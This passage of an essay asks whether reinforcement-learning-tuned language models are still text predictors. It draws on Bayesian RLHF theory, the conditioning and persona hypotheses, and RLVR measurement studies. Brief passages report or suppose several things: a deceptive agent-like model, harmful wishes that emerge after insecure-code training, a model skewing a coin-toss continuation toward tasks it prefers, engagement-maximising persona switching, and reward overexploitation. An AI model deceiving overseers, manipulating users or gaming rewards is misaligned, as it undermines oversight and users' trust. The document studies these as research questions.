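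These probabilities are the best possible for an objective made up of the average reward minus the KL penalty. With β = 1, leaving the model alone scores 0.5. Always answering C earns the full reward of 2 but pays a penalty of log 10, for a total of −0.30. The tuned probabilities in the table score 0.77, and nothing can beat that. To see why, substitute the formula for *T* into the objective, which becomes

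> β log *Z* − β × (KL divergence of *P* from *T*)

The first part doesn't depend on *P*. The divergence is the average of log(*P*/*T*) over answers sampled from *P*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when *P* equals *T*.

Subtracting 2 from every reward doesn't change the ideal tuned model, because *Z* adjusts, but the factors for A, B and C become 0.14, 0.37 and 1. These can be treated as the chances that a grader accepts each answer. If you draw many answers from the original model and keep only those the grader accepts, you will have A, B and C in the proportions 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. So the ideal tuned model gives the probability that the original model would have written an answer, given that the grader accepted it. In an example from Korbak and colleagues, the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and the ideal result is the original model's distribution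 over texts, given that they are inoffensive.

The LessWrong example of "Once" and "Happy" used invented numbers to illustrate the effect on first tokens, but we can now calculate it. If B and C begin with the same token, that token's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.72 at β = 1. Its factor is the average of exp(reward) over the answers that the original model would write after it, which is 0.75 × 2.72 + 0.25 × 7.39 = 3.89. The token that opens A has a factor of only 1.

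In the ideal case, a tuned model's numbers measure how probable a continuation is multiplied by how good it is, although another commenter there concluded that they measure only how good it is. Anyone who also has the original model can separate quality from probability. Tuning multiplied C's probability by 3.43 and A's by 0.46, and the log of the ratio between those factors is 2, the difference in their rewards.

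### How much the Bayesian result proves

This lets people who call tuned models predictors say precisely what the ideal tuned model predicts, which is the text a filtered version of another model would write. That is a strange thing to predict, and nobody has a collection of such text to check the predictions against.

The description also fits any model *P* that gives some probability to the same answers as *Q*. If each answer's reward is β log(*P*/*Q*), the formula returns *P* exactly. By the same algebra, a chess program's winning policy is a Bayesian update of random legal moves, but few people would call it a predictor of random moves. Calling a tuned model a "predictor" is informative only if the original probabilities still have a large influence, which depends on β and on how far apart the rewards are.

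As β approaches 0, that influence disappears. In the example, β = 0.1 already gives C about 99.99%. A blog version of the paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, describes this kind of collapse in a model trained with no penalty. Researchers rewarded the model for any text containing the word "Paris". One mention earned the full reward, and countless different sentences would have qualified, but the model's output ended up with very little variety and mentioned Paris as often as possible.

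At the other extreme, an answer with an original probability of zero stays at zero, because multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero. This rules out very little, since language models give almost nothing a probability of exactly zero. An answer that starts at one in a million reaches about 50% if its reward is 14β higher than that of every other answer, and with β at 0.01 that is a gap of only 0.14. In practice, the difficulty is that the model has to write the answer during training before anyone can score it. The moves that Shen and colleagues found on hard chess puzzles were nearly absent beforehand, which is consistent with this.

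Real training only approximates *T*. There may be no setting of the model's parameters that produces exactly those probabilities, and developers estimate the objective from a limited number of sampled answers. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* that the approximation is also biased. The KL divergence here counts only answers that the model in training writes, so leaving out a good answer adds little to the divergence, and the model tends to concentrate on a few high-reward answers. Korbak and colleagues also note that their Bayesian theory doesn't explain why earlier experiments found that reward rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF.

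A bigger problem is that the result requires the KL penalty, which many developers of 2026 models have dropped. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up learning and that Kimi's recipes from K2 to K3 have no penalty and no reference model. His own team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. In an earlier lecture, he saw the penalty returning in long agentic runs. But developers now mostly control drift in those runs between the version of the model that writes the answers and the version being updated, according to *Lecture 10*, and that doesn't tie the model to its original predictions.

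Even without the penalty, tuned models may stay near their original predictions. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that when many solutions earn a high reward, reinforcement learning tends to settle on one close to the starting model. This is an observed tendency, which the Bayesian proof does not cover.

Readers of the blog version also disagreed about whether a tuned model should stay close to the original text distribution. One argued that the best action is not random, so a well-trained model often should put all its probability on one output. This reader said the penalty "feels like more of a hack" and that developers who want variety can reward it. Another replied that the penalty is a principled choice for anyone who wants a model that predicts the world well, because it lets them treat feedback as selecting one part of the original distribution. The author thought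 the answer depends on whether one wants "a decision-maker acting in a world" or a model of a distribution over texts. By that standard, companies that train models to complete long tasks with tools mostly want a decision-maker.

### A conditioned predictor or an agent?

The Bayesian result describes which probabilities are best, but not how a network computes them. A model might predict text under an extra condition, such as "a very helpful person wrote this answer", or it might work out which answer will score well and write that. These two methods could produce identical behavior in training.

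In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues discuss the possibility that a tuned model is a conditioned predictor, which they call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. They considered it "plausible, but uncertain", and were interested in what it meant for safety. If the hypothesis is right, developers can look for a safe condition and choose rewards that select it. If the model is instead an agent pursuing some objective, it may keep pursuing that objective, perhaps deceptively, even when the condition changes.

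They thought the answer depended largely on how training finds its solutions. Under what they call high path dependence, the starting point and order of training strongly influence the final model. This favours the hypothesis, because training starts from a predictor, but the hypothesis could still fail. A base model needs some machinery for planning in order to predict people who plan. RLHF might first make the model predict one very helpful agent, then remove everything except that agent's planning, since the model no longer has to predict anyone else.

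In the low path dependence scenario, training tends to find the simplest solution that scores well, wherever it starts. They thought the hypothesis was substantially less likely to hold in this scenario. A prompt supplies the condition as text, but a tuned model has to store the condition in its parameters, and a full description of the right sort of helpful agent could be complicated. An agent that has a simple goal and works out during training what it must do to earn reward could be simpler.

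For the high path dependence case, Hubinger and colleagues suggested mixing in pretraining text or using a KL penalty, so that the model has to remain capable of general prediction. InstructGPT's main recipe did both. The recipes Lambert describes without a KL penalty lack one of these safeguards, so the hypothesis is harder to assume for newer models than it was in 2023. That isn't evidence that those models have become agents in the relevant sense. Hubinger and colleagues expected that settling such questions would require looking inside the models.

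### The assistant as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic argue that a base model learns to simulate many characters because predicting text by and about people requires it, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a user of Claude is talking to something like a character in a story that the model generates. Anthropic's short summary, also titled *The persona selection model*, describes the Assistant after post-training as still an enacted persona, "just a more tailored one".

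A base model can already play this part if the prompt looks like a conversation with a helpful assistant. In earlier work that Marks and colleagues cite, the prompt contained fourteen sample conversations. The more interesting evidence concerns how tuning generalises:

- Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests. It then also expressed wishes to harm people in unrelated conversations. When the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same code did not have this broader effect.
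- Another team trained a model on many paraphrases of a statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. Told to answer as Pangolin, the model used German, although the training included no examples of it doing so.

Both results make sense if training changes what the model predicts about a character. The first is weaker evidence than it looks, because many well-meaning programmers write insecure code out of ignorance, so a persona theory could probably also have explained a harmless result. The effect of changing the prompt is harder to explain without something like a character, since the code stayed the same.

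Lu and colleagues found further evidence in a model's internal activity. One direction in that activity separates assistant-like characters from others, and the same direction exists in the base model, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Marks and colleagues caution that researchers may find patterns left over from pretraining easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence towards their own theory.

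Outside the chat format, tuned models can still behave much like base models and continue a document. In one case, when given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers of a conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the words as part of a programming notebook file and continued with the file's metadata instead of a poem.

Another of their tests suggested the opposite. The researchers wrote a user's message that promised a probability puzzle if a coin came up heads and a request for help poisoning a city's water supply if it came up tails. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's message after "it came up". The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, it consistently favoured whichever result led to the task that Claude tends to prefer, while the base model usually gave each side about 50%, as a good predictor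 of text about coin tosses should. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other text, or that the model itself may have acquired preferences, but the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

They take this as evidence against viewing tuned models as purely predictive. They also think it is "somewhat too strong" to say that all fine-tuning amounts to updating a predictor on new evidence, which is the strict version of the conditioning idea. Some internal features appear only after post-training, although Minder and colleagues found that these made up less than 1% of the total in one setting. That figure is hard to interpret because a few new features could have a large effect on behaviour.

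The paper leaves open how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains. It discusses the possibility of a simple mechanism that switches between characters. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to present whichever character each user finds most engaging, even though none of the characters has that goal. Every reply would sound like a person from the training data, but knowing the characters would not be enough to predict the system's behaviour.

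Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether the theory will last. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without human examples, as it did in programs that taught themselves chess and Go. Much longer post-training could therefore make models less like the characters they started from. Training on tasks far from anything in human writing, such as handling raw data from industrial sensors, might do the same. Post-training grew a great deal in 2025, and they had not noticed the theory becoming less useful, though they call this an intuitive impression and give no measurement.

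## How far do tuned models depart from text prediction when measured?

Researchers have measured how well tuned models still predict text and how far their output distributions have moved from those of the base models. The results of the two kinds of test seem to conflict.

### Tuned models predict text worse

The standard score for a text forecaster is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average pretraining loss, −log *p*, over the tokens of a text. Lower is better. A model that gave every true token a probability of 10% would have a perplexity of 10, the same as if it guessed blindly among ten options each time. The four tokens that tingerwu's small model chose, with probabilities of 63%, 56%, 38% and 13%, have a perplexity of about 2.75.

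*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with chat models that developers had made from them by RLHF and similar methods. The comparison used nine collections of text, including Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers, recent BBC news, example instructions and chat transcripts. The tuned models had higher perplexity on all nine, meaning they predicted the text less well. This was true even of the chat transcripts, which are much closer than Wikipedia to what developers had tuned the models to produce.

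To test whether further training would restore the tuned models' skill, Li and colleagues gave both kinds of model more next-token training on each collection. The tuned models still did worse. Longer training might have closed the gap, so the skill may not be lost for good, but it wasn't easy to recover.

Tuning also made the models worse at ranking candidate words, so the problem wasn't only overconfidence. Li and colleagues used passages whose last word the model has to guess, and counted how many wrong candidates it ranked above the right one. For the Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, the average rose from 6.2 before tuning to 8.6 after. For the 7-billion version, it rose from 7.6 to 10.0. The larger model's first guess was still right almost as often as before (66.5% of the time, down from 67.6%).

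When the tuned models continued their own text, they gave the top token a probability of nearly 0.9 on average, against well below 0.7 for the base models. On text written by people, they were slightly less certain than the base models. They also repeated themselves across answers: in 100 answers to the same prompt, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in 60 on average. Li and colleagues suggest that a model has to make its own future text predictable to carry a long answer through to the end, and that this conflicts with keeping an accurate spread of probabilities over what other writers might say. The explanation is reasonable, but they argue for it more than they test it.

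These tuned models had become worse predictors in the sense of forecasting existing text. They can still forecast their own text very well, but so can any program that draws tokens from its own probabilities, because it will pick a token with a 90% probability 90% of the time.

The experiment doesn't show which part of tuning caused the decline. It compared base models only with finished chat models, which had undergone both instruction tuning and preference training, and instruction tuning uses the next-token loss. The models also predate RLVR becoming standard.

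### Most token probabilities barely move

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of RLVR by comparing the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it, trained with the RLVR recipes SimpleRL and DAPO. Each tuned model answered problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. At every token of the answer, the researchers compared the tuned model's output distribution with the one the base model would have given at the same point. They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from zero for identical distributions to 0.69 for distributions with no overlap.

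The divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. DAPO has no KL penalty, so such a penalty can't explain why its probabilities barely changed at most positions.

These percentages are less dramatic than they sound. Many tokens in a mathematical answer are almost forced, such as the next digit when copying a number, and no training method would change them. The main measurement also considered only the most probable tokens that together made up 70% of the probability. It would therefore show no change if tuning raised a token from 75% to 99%, which is the kind of sharpening Li and colleagues found. However, Meng and colleagues report that the pattern held with other cut-offs and with estimates of the full distributions.

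They also fine-tuned the same base model on example answers, keeping the ordinary next-token loss, and this shifted many more positions than RLVR did. That result counts against the counterclaim, whose supporters usually reason that a new objective must produce a different kind of output. A likely reason for the result is that RLVR trains on answers the model wrote itself, which already had high probability under the model, while fine-tuning uses text from elsewhere. The result also makes me suspect that instruction tuning caused a good part of the perplexity increase in the 2024 study, though experiments on different models can't settle that.

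A few changed tokens can still matter a great deal. In another experiment, the base model wrote the answers, but wherever the two models disagreed by more than a set amount, the tuned model chose the token instead:

| Tuned model and test | Tokens changed by the swaps | Base model's accuracy | Accuracy with swaps | Tuned model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 3.9% (38 per answer) | 8.2% | over 25% | 25.5% |
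| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 1.5% (13 per answer) | 5.3% | over 14% | 12.7% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 7.8% (280 per answer) | 8.2% | over 44% | 44.8% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 6.5% (230 per answer) | 5% | over 33% | 32% |

Conversely, replacing about 29 tokens in each SimpleRL answer on AIME 2024 with the base model's tokens brought accuracy back down to about 8%. Most of the replacements looked sensible to a human reader, but they led to worse answers.

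Both sides can use this result. Someone who calls tuned models predictors can point out that the base model wrote over 90% of the tokens in the successful answers. Someone who disagrees can reply that a chess player who changes one move in 25 may be playing a very different game. The experiment also needed the tuned model at every step to find where their outputs differed, so it doesn't show that the base model could have made these choices by itself.

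Where the distributions differed clearly, the tuned model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's most likely tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. Meng and colleagues say these rare cases may matter disproportionately, since DAPO, the stronger model, had more of them.

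This pattern depends on the method. In *Rebellious Student*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) changed GRPO to favour surprising choices that led to correct answers. The model scores each of its correct answers twice, once as usual and once with a known correct solution provided. Training then gives extra weight to tokens that were less likely with the solution than without it. The trained model was over ten times as likely as models trained with the other methods tested to rank first a token that the base model had given a probability below 0.1%. Only about half of its top 20 candidates were also in the base model's top 20, against roughly 80% for ordinary GRPO.

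The measurement covered just 30 hard problems, drawn from the same collection that the models trained on. But the method also did better than GRPO on separate tests. GRPO raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score on AIME 2024 from 10.4% to 19.8%, while the new method raised it to 27.9%. With an already post-trained version of Qwen3-8B, the advantage over GRPO on the same test shrank to 0.4 points. The common recipes therefore seem to keep models close to the base model's candidates, but reinforcement learning doesn't require this.

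### Does RLVR add abilities?

If RLVR only makes a model favor some of the answers it could already have written, the tuned model looks like a base model with a good filter, much as in the Bayesian account of RLHF. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They used pass@*k*, a score that counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

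An invented example with two problems shows why the number of attempts matters:

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| Tuned model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The tuned model is far better with one attempt. With 256 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶), so it outperforms the tuned model.

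Yue and colleagues found this crossover in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its tuned version when each had 128 attempts. Raising the tuned model's randomness to match the base model's did not close the gap, so the tuned model's less varied answers were not the only reason for it. In a check of just two problems, the perplexity that a base model gave to its tuned version's answers was at the low end of the range for the base model's own answers. This means the base model would have been quite likely to write such answers itself.

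Distillation, or fine-tuning a model on a stronger model's answers, did raise the whole curve. By this measure, next-token training added abilities and reinforcement learning did not. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that better exploration, or training over many turns of interaction with an environment, might change it.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that AIME answers are whole numbers, so a model with hundreds of attempts can sometimes guess the right one despite bad reasoning. They repeated the test with Qwen2.5-32B and its DAPO version and got the same crossover. But when they counted an attempt only if another language model also judged the reasoning correct, the tuned model stayed ahead up to 1,024 attempts on AIME 2024 and 2025.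 The advantage was smaller on two easier benchmarks and absent on a third, which contains many physics problems. In programming, where guessing is much harder, they found gains from RLVR on most versions of a benchmark without the extra check, but there they started from a distilled model.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection about guessing and checked some of the reasoning by hand. For five of six hard AIME problems that the base model had solved, they found at least one properly reasoned solution. Six problems are too few to outweigh the larger test by Wen and colleagues, but that test uses a language model as judge, and Wen and colleagues inspected only some of its verdicts. I find their objection convincing for AIME, but it doesn't explain the crossover in programming that Yue and colleagues also reported.

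A falling total can also hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, while other problems that had been solvable no longer were. But the base model may already have been able to solve some of the problems it failed, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts.

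GRPO gives a model no training signal from a problem when every answer in the group is wrong, which limits it on the hardest problems. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near or just beyond the model's limit, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to them and then ran GRPO. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Although the title mentions only reinforcement learning, the method also uses distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to work.

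Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR improves sub-tasks the model can already do, which then combine into solutions that were absent from the base model. For example, if a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time, it will complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will succeed about 35% of the time. People who agree on these measurements could still disagree about whether this is a new ability or ten old ones done more reliably. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the current consensus is that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

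### A task where prediction alone is impractical

In *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) studied a task simple enough to analyse mathematically, which is to determine whether a string of ones and zeros contains an odd or even number of ones. The training text mixes short examples with rare long ones that work through the string. They showed that next-token training alone needs extreme amounts of data or computation in this setting, while adding reinforcement learning afterwards succeeds. For a simplified type of model, they proved that the combination learns efficiently as long as the share of long examples isn't exponentially small in the length of the string.

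A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose 5% of the examples are long, and the model is always right when it works through the string and right half the time when it doesn't. A perfect forecaster of this text would write long answers 5% of the time and be right 52.5% of the time. If training then rewards correct answers, long answers earn the reward twice as often as short ones. If each round reweights answers by their reward, the odds of a long answer double every round. After ten rounds, about 98% of answers are long and almost all are correct.

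The model in this example gets better at the task by becoming worse at predicting its training text. That supports the counterclaim's distinction between the two objectives. But the training text already contained the long method, so the result also fits the view that reinforcement learning amplifies what the model learned in pretraining. Tsilivis and colleagues saw the same effects when they tuned Llama models on mathematics problems.

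### How much does each stage contribute?

In a 2026 exchange on LessWrong, one user suggested that it is now misleading to think of leading models as text predictors with some post-training, and more accurate to call them reinforcement-learning models that started out as text predictors. In this view, pretraining supplies the concepts, reinforcement learning plays a growing role, and there is no reason for models to stop at imitating the best human programmers or mathematicians.

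Others replied that reinforcement learning provides much less information than pretraining, which gives a signal for every token. Reinforcement learning gives a few bits for a whole answer, and a right-or-wrong check gives at most one. One commenter guessed that a typical task takes about 1,000 tokens per reward, so reinforcement learning would need to make up 99.9% of training to shape a model as much as pretraining does, but they thought this figure was probably too high. Another pointed out that the update still reaches every token of the answer, and that the information may be more useful than the number of bits suggests.

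The token swaps support that last reply. Changing 38 tokens in an answer of roughly 1,000 tripled accuracy, so a training stage that provides little information can still greatly change what a model can do. But a large improvement doesn't show that reinforcement learning supplied most of the ability. Someone in the exchange noted that models' written reasoning is still recognisably human language, which suggests that pretraining still has a strong influence.

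Participants also worried that the studies playing down RLVR had not used the leading models. Most of the experiments above used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, on problems that people had already solved. At least one leading system has since helped to solve an unsolved problem. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he found it with Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). No existing text contained a proof for Claude to reproduce, so either Claude does more than predict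 text, or a system that only predicts text can go beyond what people have already written.

The proof alone doesn't settle which of the two is wrong, because Claude had been through both pretraining and post-training and also had human help. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge describing how he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". To find out how much reinforcement learning contributed, someone would have to give Claude's base model the same problem and guidance.
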